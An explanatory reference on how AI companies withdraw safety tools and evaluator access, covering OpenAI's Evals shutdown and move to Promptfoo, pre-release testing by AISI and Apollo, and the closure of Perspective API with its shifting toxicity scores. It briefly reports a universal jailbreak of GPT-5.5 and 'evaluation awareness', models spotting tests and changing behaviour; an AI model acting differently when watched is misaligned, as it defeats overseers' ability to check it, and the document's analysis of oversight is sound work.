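# How AI companies withdraw safety tools and evaluation access, and what users and auditors can do about it

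## What it means to withdraw a safety tool or access to a model

AI companies provide many of the tools and much of the access that other people need to check their systems, and they can withdraw both. On 3 June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told developers that it would close Evals, an online platform they used to test how well AI models performed their chosen tasks. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the tests stored on the platform became read-only on 31 October, and the platform was due to shut down on 30 November. Customers had about 180 days' notice, according to Infobae's *OpenAI cerrará el 30 de noviembre Agent Builder* (2026). OpenAI recommended that they move to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool whose maker it had agreed in March to buy.

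### Evaluations, graders and APIs

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of an AI model. It consists of a set of inputs, the model's answers, and a way of scoring those answers. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a help desk that wants a model to sort support tickets into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The developer writes an instruction for the model and uploads sample tickets, each labeled by a person. A complaint that a monitor won't turn on should be labeled "Hardware", and a question about the best restaurants in Cleveland should be labeled "Other". The platform sends every ticket to the model and collects the answers.

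A grader then scores the answers. In the help-desk example, the grader is a simple rule that passes an answer if it exactly matches the human label. Many safety questions have no single right answer. It takes some judgement to decide whether a reply is abusive or gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, so developers use a classifier or a second AI model as the grader for such tasks. The score then also depends on the grader, and changing the grader can change the score even when the tested model stays the same.

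All of this runs through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. A business that builds on an OpenAI model usually has no copy of it. Its software sends text to OpenAI's servers and gets text back, and OpenAI decides which requests the API accepts and what it returns. With Evals, customers also kept their test data, graders and results on OpenAI's servers. They could use the platform to test other companies' models too, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explained, so closing Evals also affects checks on those models.

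### Who checks, and why they depend on the provider

The provider is the company that runs a model or tool and decides who may use it. Its business customers build products on the model and test it for their own purposes. Consumers use the finished product and see little except its answers. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test the provider's models or safeguards, including research groups such as Apollo Research and METR, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their work varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* covers independent tests of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's own methods, and probing by subject specialists.

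An auditor's work is broader than an evaluator's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or an organisation, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit can draw on both, and examines a company's records, technology and statements to give assurance that the statements are accurate or that the company meets a standard. An evaluator might measure how often a model assists with a cyberattack. An auditor would also want to know whether the company ran the tests it claims to have run, and who signed off on the results. Unlike evaluators and auditors, regulators have legal powers over the provider by virtue of their role. AISI is a state body, but it tests models by agreement with the companies.

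How much any of them can learn depends on the kind of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole system, including its internal computation, and lets the evaluator train it further. In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get only the access ordinary users have, and that when a company grants more, it usually does so under a confidential contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Black-box tests are also losing some of their value. Apollo Research's *The Need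 for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) attributes this to "evaluation awareness", meaning that newer models can tell a test from real use and adapt their behaviour.

A dispute over OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 illustrates the dependence. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets users get past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

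Providers have reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can inspect a model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, and that one who can study the safety filters learns how to evade them. Leaks of either kind would help competitors or attackers. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. They judge these problems manageable with safeguards that other industries already use, but the burden still falls on the provider.

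### A working definition

Withdrawal, in the sense that this reference gives the word, is a provider's ending, refusing to renew, or narrowing of a tool or of access, where three conditions hold:

1. Outsiders relied on the tool or access.
2. The provider controls it, and can end it without their consent.
3. The loss reduces their ability to check an AI system.

The third condition excludes two of the three product closures that OpenAI announced on 3 June. Infobae reported that the announcement covered Evals; a store of reusable prompts; and Agent Builder, a visual canvas for assembling AI agents. Customers relied on all three and OpenAI controlled them, but only Evals existed to test models. Losing Agent Builder may well cost a business more money than losing Evals, but it is still an ordinary product closure.

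The definition of withdrawal does not depend on the provider's motive. A provider that has good reasons, gives long notice and offers a decent substitute is still withdrawing the tool or access. Whether the withdrawal is justified is a separate question.

### Five forms

In a shutdown, the simplest form of withdrawal, the provider announces a date after which the tool stops working for everyone. Examples include Evals and Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity.

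Refusal to renew is harder to see, because nothing already in use stops working. Access to one unreleased model does not carry over to the next, so an evaluator needs new permission each time. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI the model to test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The decision may not have been wholly Anthropic's. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Even under such pressure, the provider still has the model and decides whether to hand it over, so the condition of control holds.

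A provider can also narrow access while keeping the service open. OpenAI is doing this with self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Evaluators can use it to test whether safeguards survive such training. In May 2026 the company closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and in January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new training jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

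A provider makes a silent change when it alters a system but keeps its name. Providers often offer snapshots, fixed versions of a model with a date in the name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The model behind a name like chatgpt-image-latest is not guaranteed to stay the same. If the provider replaces the model or adjusts the filters around it, outsiders can still send queries but no longer have access to the system that was tested, and they may not know it. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors renewed access.

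The last form is closure after an acquisition, in which a provider buys the maker of a tool and then ends the tool or its support for competitors' models. This has not happened so far to Promptfoo, whose purchase OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project, and the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep supporting a range of providers. Still, OpenAI would now have a say in how a tool that tests its models develops.

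### Hard cases

Closing a tool counts as a withdrawal even if the provider replaces it with an open-source one that it also owns. OpenAI's closure of Evals is an example, though the loss may be modest. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) has customers recreate each evaluation by hand, and one user, cboisen, reports in *Deprecation notice* that they could not find a button to export evaluations. OpenAI also warns that some scores may differ between the two systems, and advises customers to validate any grader that uses a model as judge before they rely on it. A team that has tracked a model's failure rate on Evals for a year may therefore be unable to compare its new figures with its old ones.

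By contrast, Promptfoo runs on the customer's own machine, from a file that the customer keeps. The wiki page *Promptfoo* on ai-era.pages.dev reports that the code carries the permissive MIT licence and that a banner on the tool's website announces it is now part of OpenAI. The licence lets anyone go on using and altering the published code. Customers previously relied on a tool that the provider could shut down. OpenAI could stop developing Promptfoo, but it could not switch off the copies that people already have.

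Mint reported that an Australian government website was among the systems targeted during recent testing of advanced models. A provider that pauses outside cyber evaluations to prevent damage from such tests temporarily narrows access that evaluators relied on, so the pause counts as a withdrawal under the definition. Preventing damage is among the strongest justifications for a withdrawal, but that justification would weaken if the provider resumed its own tests while still excluding outside evaluators, because the danger would no longer explain why only they were excluded.

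Access that a provider promises but never delivers is a broken promise rather than a withdrawal, because evaluators never had it. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. The programme that followed in November was narrower. Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages, according to a critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Cutting back access after an evaluator had started work under an agreement would be different. In December Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public over the scope of Apollo's assessment, as El Badil's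 *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reported.

Retiring an old model usually falls outside the definition as well. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and for most customers this is routine software maintenance. There is also less reason to check a model that is no longer in service. But researchers who have published results about the model can no longer repeat their tests, and neither can their critics. Charnock and colleagues count sustained access to a superseded model as important for independent replication. For those researchers the retirement is a withdrawal, even if the commercial reason is ordinary. The case for calling it a withdrawal is stronger if some customers keep access. OpenAI mentions that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date, so people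 could be subject to the decisions of a system that outsiders can no longer query.

### Rights and permissions

Most of the access in these examples depends on permission. AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about its permanence, as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

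If a provider withdraws access, someone with a legal right to it can go to a court or a regulator to compel the provider to restore it or answer for refusing, while someone who only had permission can only ask for it back. Contracts also create rights, but only for the period and on the terms that the parties agreed. A published policy is weaker than it may look. OpenAI, for example, states that it gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it makes an exception for safety and compliance concerns and allows for as little as two weeks' notice for preview models.

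### Exit and voice

People who hold only a permission can leave, or they can stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the standard account of how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. He argued that easy exit tends to weaken voice, because people who can leave easily seldom bother to complain, and those who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to go. But some possibility of exit also makes voice more effective, since a firm has more reason to listen to a customer who might leave. Loyalty, his third term, delays exit and so gives complaints time to have an effect.

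Withdrawal fits this account imperfectly. The firm in Hirschman's account wants to keep its customers, whereas a provider that closes a tool has asked its users to leave it. Their exit hurts the provider only if they also take their spending on models elsewhere. Business customers and consumers can both do that, but consumers will rarely hear that an evaluator has lost access to the model behind a product.

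Third-party evaluators can hardly go elsewhere, because only OpenAI can let them examine an unreleased OpenAI model. If they decline the work, they learn nothing about the model. Their remaining option is to raise objections with the company that will decide on their next request. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI offers some protection. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain to readers how the removals affect its conclusions.

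## Evaluation products that AI companies have shut down

Customers who lose an evaluation product can usually switch to another one, unlike evaluators who lose access to an unreleased model. Switching still has drawbacks, and a major one is losing records of past tests. OpenAI's closure of Evals is a useful case study because the company published a timetable and instructions for leaving.

### How OpenAI closed Evals

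Evals kept the definition of a test (its data format and graders) separate from each run, so a developer could run the same test on different models and compare the results. According to OpenAI's guide to the product, the platform reported how many cases passed, failed or produced an error after each run, with separate counts for each grader. OpenAI recommended evaluations especially to customers upgrading to a new model.

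The notice of 3 June gave customers 150 more days to edit their evaluations, then 30 days of read-only access. The closure included the graders that OpenAI had documented for Evals, but graders for fine-tuning follow a separate timetable. On 9 July, five weeks after the notice, OpenAI Academy's *Builder Bootcamp* (2026) still offered a live session on running tests with the Evals API. Its advice on choosing criteria and reading results would apply to any tool, but a developer who built on the API after that session had less than four months before evaluations became read-only.

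The timing was also awkward for customers still using GPT-5 or o3, which OpenAI planned to retire on 11 December, eleven days after closing Evals. OpenAI advises customers in that position to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. It recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5 in an earlier version of its list of retirements, but by mid-November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. Evals was already read-only by then, so a customer who had tested GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have needed another tool to test GPT-6.1 Sol.

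OpenAI's Evals platform probably closed on schedule, but the available reports do not establish it. The evidence is better for Agent Builder, which OpenAI was closing on the same day. A later update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), the launch post for a bundle of agent-building products, states that both would be unavailable from 30 November onward. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI spegne Agent Builder* reports that Agent Builder closed on that date but does not mention Evals. Chinaz's *AI日报*, a Chinese news digest, also reports the closure of Agent Builder and adds that the related API and evaluations have become read-only. That could mean that Evals stayed visible past its deadline, or the digest could be repeating what had happened in October. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 1 December, still described the shutdown only as scheduled.

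The exact shutdown date matters most to customers who had not saved their work. OpenAI closed another hosted product, the Assistants API, on 26 August 2026 after a year's notice. The next day, a developer asked on the company's forum how to recover the instructions for a help bot. The developer wrote in *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* that a former colleague had written them in the dashboard years earlier and nobody had kept a copy. The bot's document store was still readable, but every request for the instructions returned an error.

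Evals customers ran a similar risk, because their test cases and grading criteria were on OpenAI's servers too. Infobae reported that the Italian developer Pasquale Pillitteri treated 29 November as the last safe day for exports because OpenAI had given no hour or time zone for the Agent Builder deadline. He also advised customers to copy their evaluation criteria and test cases separately, because Agent Builder's exported code does not include them.

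### Recreating an evaluation in Promptfoo

The migration OpenAI recommends is manual. A customer installs Promptfoo, obtains an API key for the model under test, and writes a configuration file. For the help desk that sorts support tickets, the file would contain the instruction to the model, the model's name, the sample tickets with their human labels, and an assertion (Promptfoo's term for a condition an answer must meet) that the answer equals the label. One command runs the tickets through the model, and a second opens the results in a viewer on the customer's machine.

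An exact-match rule like this is easy to copy. OpenAI's warning about differing scores concerns graders that measure similarity. Suppose a customer passes any answer whose similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.80. If the old system scores a reply at 0.82 and the new one scores it at 0.78, the reply now fails even though the tested model has not changed. When a grader uses a second AI model as judge, its results can change for more reasons, since they depend on which model does the judging and how the customer words the criteria. Evaluations that involve tools or agents take even more work, because the customer has to connect those to Promptfoo separately and test the connection.

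There seems to have been an easier route, at least in theory, through an export button that would have produced a ready-to-run Promptfoo file. When cboisen looked for the button in the summer, the only export cboisen found gave a JSONL file, a text format with one record per line. Someone signing as "Mark G." explained in a reply that this file holds the results of a finished run and lacks the prompts, graders and settings needed to repeat it, and that some types of evaluation could not yet be exported in the runnable form. By late October the guide covered only manual recreation, which OpenAI noted there did not need an export feature.

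### What customers lose and gain

The first thing users lose is an unbroken history of results. Suppose the old grader flagged dangerous medical advice in 2% of a company's chatbot tests in September, and the new grader flagged it in 4% in December. The chatbot may have become worse, or the new grader may be stricter.

A customer who saved the old answers can check whether the new grader changed the score by running those answers through it. Because the answers are the same, any difference in the score must come from the grading. Customers who left GPT-5's answers on Evals without saving a copy could generate new ones until 11 December. After that, most customers would lose access to the model and could no longer make the comparison.

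Customers also lose a shared place to review results. Evals kept tests, runs and results in a dashboard on OpenAI's platform, where colleagues who don't program could see them. OpenAI lists dataset review and step-by-step prompt improvement among the features that do not move to Promptfoo. Promptfoo has its own viewer, and results can be shared, but someone has to set this up and run the tests from a command line. Lawyers or content specialists who judge the difficult answers therefore become more dependent on engineers.

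In return, the customer can keep the configuration file next to the product's code and run the tests automatically whenever a programmer changes the code, a practice called continuous integration. Promptfoo also supports red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, and OpenAI encourages customers to add such tests once the basic migration works. Customers who later want to leave Promptfoo can convert the file to another product's format. Langfuse publishes instructions for doing this, though it sells a competing evaluation product and so has an interest in making the move look easy. Test cases become dataset items and assertions become evaluators, but the customer must also replace the configuration file with code that runs the experiment.

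In an earlier shutdown, in October 2025, OpenAI removed its text-moderation models, which flag harmful text. It gave developers six months' notice and told them to use the newer omni-moderation model. OpenAI also hosts that model and can retire it, so those developers may have to migrate again. A customer who moves from Evals to a local copy of Promptfoo has to migrate only once.

This may be part of OpenAI's reasoning, though the company has said little about why it closed Evals. Its migration guide presents Promptfoo as a more flexible way to run and maintain tests. Chinaz interprets the closure of Agent Builder as a shift from visual tools to tools that developers customise in code, with higher migration costs at first and more control for businesses later. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had agreed in March to buy a popular evaluation tool and did not want to maintain two. The change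 is still odd for customers who had followed the company's earlier advice. When OpenAI launched AgentKit in October 2025, it listed "manual eval pipelines" among the burdens it wanted to relieve developers of, but eight months later it asked them to rebuild their evaluations by hand.

### When the provider owns the tool that tests it

Promptfoo was already widely used when OpenAI announced the purchase. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in March that more than 350,000 developers had tried it since 2024, 130,000 were active each month, and teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. The deal was still subject to closing conditions then, but Promptfoo's introductory page on GitHub now describes the project as part of OpenAI.

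One concern is a conflict of interest. The people who maintain a testing tool decide which attacks it includes, how its built-in graders judge answers, and how soon it supports a competitor's new model. These are ordinary engineering decisions, but a small bias in any of them could make one provider's models look safer than another's. Customers would have trouble noticing, because a weak test and a safe model both produce few failures. The bias could arise without bad faith, since a team inside OpenAI will know OpenAI's models best and may well fix problems with them first.

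A second worry is that OpenAI could keep its promise to go on developing the open-source version of Promptfoo and still put the most useful new tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents as "coworkers". Customers would then again depend on a service that OpenAI controls. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier. The plans include automated security testing, checks during development, and reports that help a business document its testing for compliance.

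The MIT licence partly addresses this concern. Because the code is public, customers and competitors can check the graders and attacks for bias. If OpenAI neglected support for other companies' models, someone could copy the project and continue it under another name. Customers can also write their own assertions and choose their own judge model to depend less on the maintainers' choices.

The licence lets others maintain an independent version, but it does not provide people to do that work or oblige OpenAI to publish future improvements. Promptfoo had 23 employees at the time of the deal, and its founders announced that the company was joining OpenAI. Red-team tests also go out of date as providers train their models against known attacks, so an unmaintained copy would slowly become too easy to pass. The licence therefore protects customers much better against a sudden shutdown than against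 neglect. There is no evidence so far that OpenAI has weakened the tool or favoured its own models in it.

Neptune.ai offered a hosted service that customers used to record and compare training runs while developing AI models. OpenAI bought the company, the hosted service closed, and any data customers had not exported was deleted. Training records are only partly a safety tool, but a developer may need them to find out when a model's behaviour changed. Customers who had not exported their records had nothing on their own machines comparable to a local copy of Promptfoo.

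### How users reacted

Few people objected publicly to the end of Evals. OpenAI opened a forum thread for each of the three closures it announced on 3 June, and by mid-November the forum listed the following activity.

| Product | Replies | Views | Replies per 1,000 views |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evals | 6 | 854 | 7.0 |
| Prompt objects | 25 | 2,752 | 9.1 |
| Agent Builder | 20 | 2,662 | 7.5 |

The notice about prompt objects, the reusable prompts that customers stored with OpenAI, received four times as many replies as the one about Evals, but it also had more than three times as many views. The three threads had similar numbers of replies per view, and the Evals thread had only six replies, so one more would raise its rate by a sixth. The main difference is that fewer people read the Evals notice.

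Most of the Evals thread is about cboisen's unsuccessful search for the export button, which other users tried to help with. There was frustration about the instructions, but nobody asked OpenAI to keep the product. Users in the thread on prompt objects did object to the closure. One called it a very bad idea and asked OpenAI to reconsider. Another asked how developers could keep their clients' trust if the work those clients had paid for was "to be deleted less than one year after being written", and said they would look for a provider with a more sustainable policy. A user whose separate post a moderator had merged into the discussion complained about having to change "many, many projects" and getting less functionality in return.

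Several participants asked why OpenAI was doing this. One developer replied that the company had not really explained, but that it kept closing products hosted in its dashboard and moving the work into customers' own code. The same developer advised against switching to Google's Gemini in protest, because customers would have to learn a different software development kit, rewrite the connections to other software and adjust every prompt, which would add to the work they were trying to avoid. The developer recommended moving the stored instructions into one's own database instead, which would also make it easier to change providers later. Another user had already done much the same for several websites and mobile apps. In the Agent Builder thread, a participant warned against moving prompts from Agent Builder into prompt objects, which would be shut down on the same day.

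None of this changed the timetable. In mid-November OpenAI still gave 30 November as the shutdown date for all three products.

The thread counts do not establish that Evals was unimportant to its users. They do not account for the number or size of each product's customers, and a big company with a complaint is more likely to contact its OpenAI representative than to post on a public forum. Views include repeat visits, and replies include offers of help as well as objections. Some people do seem to have relied on Evals. A January thread about faults in its dashboard had collected 11 replies, nearly twice as many as the notice of its closure.

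Some closures also have noticeable effects sooner than others. An application that fetches its instructions from a prompt object stops working properly on the day the object disappears, and its developer hears from angry clients. An application that loses its tests keeps running as before. Its developer may notice the loss only months later, when a new model version introduces a fault that the old tests would have caught, and by then forum discussion of the shutdown will have ended. The application's users are even less likely to object, since most of them never knew the tests existed.

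## The closure of Perspective API

Perspective is a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, has run it since 2017 and plans to shut it down on 31 December 2026. Websites use it to moderate discussions, and researchers use it to measure online abuse and to test language models. Its scores appear in hundreds of published papers, so the closure also affects whether anyone can check past research, whereas OpenAI's closure of Evals mainly affected customers' private records.

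Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing Perspective API because "AI capabilities have evolved, and there is now less demand for a standalone tool". It adds that its mission is moving on to new challenges. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February 2026. It notes that other tools inspired by Perspective exist but offers no direct help with migration, whereas OpenAI published a migration guide for Evals.

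Jigsaw gave no figures for the fall in demand, but *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread among users of the forum software Discourse, contains a little evidence for it. One participant wrote that "our customers" were using a feature built on general language models, and that it could do everything Perspective did and be adapted to each community. But another user, who found an older Gemini model inadequate, had no toxicity tool except Perspective.

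### How a comment becomes a score

A website or researcher sends Perspective a short text, and the service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. People labelled a large number of comments, and Jigsaw trained a model to predict the label a new comment would get.

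*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a study of how researchers came to depend on the service, reports that Perspective's toxicity labels did not quite match its public definition of toxicity. The definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the labelling instructions let people mark a comment as toxic on either ground.

A score of 0.8 is the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, not a measure of how bad the comment is or how many readers would object to it. Jigsaw set the scale using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in most discussions, so a comment that scores 0.8 on an ordinary website can have well below an 80% chance of being toxic.

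To get a yes-or-no label, the user picks a threshold and counts every text above it as toxic. Suppose three comments score 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, all three count as toxic, and with 0.7, only one does. Researchers have used both values, and Hartmann and colleagues found that they often did not report which. Jigsaw and others published some guidance, but it offered no principled way to choose a threshold.

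The model also scores text without its context. An insult between friends gets the same score as an insult to a stranger, and a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it may get a high score.

### Why researchers adopted it

Perspective arrived when platforms had more abuse than human moderators could review. In 2017 Germany also passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. The service was free, covered 18 languages and responded in about a tenth of a second. By 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day, and publishers including *The New York Times* and Vox Media had built it into their comment sections.

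Jigsaw was also unusually open for a commercial provider. It published model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's intended use and performance, and answered researchers' criticisms. Jigsaw's *Research* lists public datasets, papers and code, and describes a public competition based on about 2 million comments.

Once some researchers had used Perspective, others had a reason to use it too, so that their results would be comparable. Two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, relied on its scores, so anyone who ran them in the standard way also depended on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective became the standard because it was an established point of reference, not necessarily because it was the most accurate tool.

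### What 241 papers used it for

The paper by Hartmann and colleagues first appeared in April 2026, and the revised version includes a survey of research that used Perspective. They searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records, of which 501 remained after they removed duplicates and obvious mismatches. They obtained the full text of 397 papers and judged that 229 had used Perspective in their own research. They found another 12 while tracing the origins of datasets for a separate part of the project, for a total of 241.

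The first author sorted the papers by hand, mostly by reading the passages around each mention of Perspective. In 83 papers, researchers used it as a baseline, comparing a new classifier against it. Another 61 used it to help evaluate language models, usually by scoring their output. Fifty were social science studies that used it to measure behaviour such as incivility among politicians, and 29 papers used it to filter a model's training data. The last 18 studied Perspective itself.

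The total is probably too low, since the team could not obtain 57 papers and found 12 more almost by accident. The division by use is less certain than the total. As a check, the team had an AI model classify the same passages. Its classifications matched the author's on 97% of decisions about whether to include a paper, but on only 80% of decisions about type of use. The author then reviewed the disagreements and changed three labels.

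The closure most affects 140 of these papers, well over half, because they used Perspective to produce measurements or select data. Anyone who wants to repeat that work exactly needs Perspective. A researcher who only needs a baseline for a new classifier can use another one.

### Scores that changed without notice

Researchers had trouble repeating such work even before the closure announcement because Jigsaw kept retraining the model. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Users could not request an earlier version, and the service did not show which version had produced a score.

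Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the service. They started with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. The creators split each sentence in two. To run the test, a researcher gives a language model the first half, called the prompt, and scores the model's continuation.

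Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts, with the text unchanged, in February 2023 and reported that the number labelled toxic was 49% lower. The counts in their table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. This is a net change, since about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way.

Many of the new scores were clearly better. Perspective scored the opening of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87 in 2020 and 0.01 in 2023. The score for the start of a sentence explaining that arthropods are invertebrates fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and scores for some prompts containing unusual swear words rose from near 0.1 to about 0.8. Moderators would welcome these corrections, but they are a problem for researchers who compare scores from 2020 with scores from 2023.

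HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 language models partly by the share of their continuations that Perspective labelled toxic. Its maintainers added models at different times and kept their original scores, so different versions of Perspective had scored different models. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations together. The toxic share changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank, since a model can also move when another overtakes it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd.

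Hartmann and colleagues say the HELM rankings were "inverted", which is too strong. The least toxic models hardly moved, and text-curie-001 was the most extreme case. The changes in rank usually wouldn't have affected a developer's choice between a model near the top and one near the bottom, but they could have led a developer to pick the wrong model from two in the lower half.

Retraining could also make a new method look better than it was. Researchers developing ways to make language models less toxic often save work by copying older methods' scores from earlier papers. If Perspective has since become more lenient, the new method's toxicity scores will be too low to compare fairly with the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues found this problem with a method called UDDIA, only months after a conference had accepted the paper on it. When they rescored UDDIA, its worst-case toxicity fell from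 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked more toxic relative to the rescored older methods than it had in the original comparison.

### What nobody can recheck after the closure

Pozzobon and colleagues made two recommendations, both of which require a working service. The first is that researchers rescore old texts whenever they compare methods. The second is that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts to rescore each time a new model is added. If the scores for that set change, the maintainers know they must rescore everything.

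Retraining had already made the version of Perspective that researchers used in 2020 unavailable before the closure. But researchers could still score old and new texts with the current version, which put them all on one scale. Pozzobon and colleagues discovered the errors this way. From January, a reader who doubts a published ranking will have no way to find out whether the models differed or Perspective changed between tests, unless someone has saved a suitable set of scores.

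As with a new grader after Evals, a different classifier can't settle the question, because it may define toxicity differently. It could still help answer a more useful question, such as which model produces insults more often, but that would require a new study.

### When one classifier filters, labels and grades

Some errors would survive even if Jigsaw had never retrained the model. Hartmann and colleagues point to circular evaluation, in which researchers judge a model with the same classifier that shaped it. Suppose that Perspective gives a high score to friendly posts containing a reclaimed slur, a term of abuse that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. The error can then pass through three stages of a language model's development:

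1. The developer scores the training text and discards whatever Perspective flags. The friendly posts disappear, and the model learns less about how that group writes.
2. Researchers use Perspective's scores as labels to train a system that steers the model away from toxic language. The friendly posts count as toxic here too, so the system steers the model away from the group's ordinary speech.
3. Researchers test the finished model by scoring its output with Perspective. The model rarely writes like the discarded posts, so it gets a good score.

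Nobody in this process asks a person whether the posts were harmful. A model that had correctly kept the harmless language would have scored worse. A test with human labels could reveal this error, because people from the group would recognise the posts as friendly and notice that the model handled such language badly.

The individual practices are well documented. Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and RealToxicityPrompts contains Perspective scores and uses the tool to grade models. Perspective's tendency to flag reclaimed slurs, African-American English and content about LGBTQ people is also documented. But Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and their survey. They did not measure how much bias combining these practices adds to any particular model.

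Closing Perspective will prevent new uses of this kind, at least with this classifier, but its scores will remain in public datasets that already use them as labels. Researchers who train models on those datasets will keep reproducing Perspective's scoring after they can no longer test Perspective itself.

### Saving the scores

Hartmann and colleagues responded by building an archive of Perspective scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they sent the contents of 77 public datasets through Perspective and obtained scores for 5,897,618 texts, about 96% of those they tried. Most failures were in languages Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. For each text the archive gives the six scores, the language and the time of the request, which is the nearest available substitute for a version number. It does not include the texts, partly to respect the terms of the original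 datasets, so users have to match the scores to their own copies. Some social media posts may no longer be available.

Researchers can still use these scores to put a good deal of older work on a common scale, by comparing sets of texts in the archive on their 2026 scores instead of published scores from different years. Developers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The 2023 scores are also still available in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, the public data from the study by Pozzobon and colleagues, so RealToxicityPrompts has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

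The archive can't score new continuations, so no one will be able to add a model released in 2027 to a ranking based on Perspective's scores. HELM's continuations are not among the 77 datasets, though the Cohere Labs data includes their 2023 scores. Researchers who still have access can save more scores until 31 December, but Jigsaw no longer accepts new users.

Hartmann and colleagues have therefore asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the annotation guidelines and the remaining data on how scores were distributed. With the models, researchers could score new texts on their own computers and perhaps rerun old tests with the version used in the original studies. The guidelines would help them work out why the model makes certain errors, such as whether it flags African-American English because of the instructions given to the people who labelled the comments.

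The paper records no reply from Jigsaw, and Jigsaw did not offer to release any of this in its closure notice. Google may not hold all the necessary rights, and Hartmann and colleagues ask for release only "where ownership permits". But a lack of rights would not explain Jigsaw's silence about the guidelines, some of which it has already published.

### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. Each responds to something that went wrong.

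| Requirement | Problem it would have prevented or reduced |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility: a citable version for every model and result | Scores that changed without a traceable cause |
| Validity: a clear account of what the tool measures | Use of toxicity scores to measure hate speech or political incivility |
| Contextuality: information about speaker, target and conversation | High scores for reclaimed slurs and for replies that condemn abuse |
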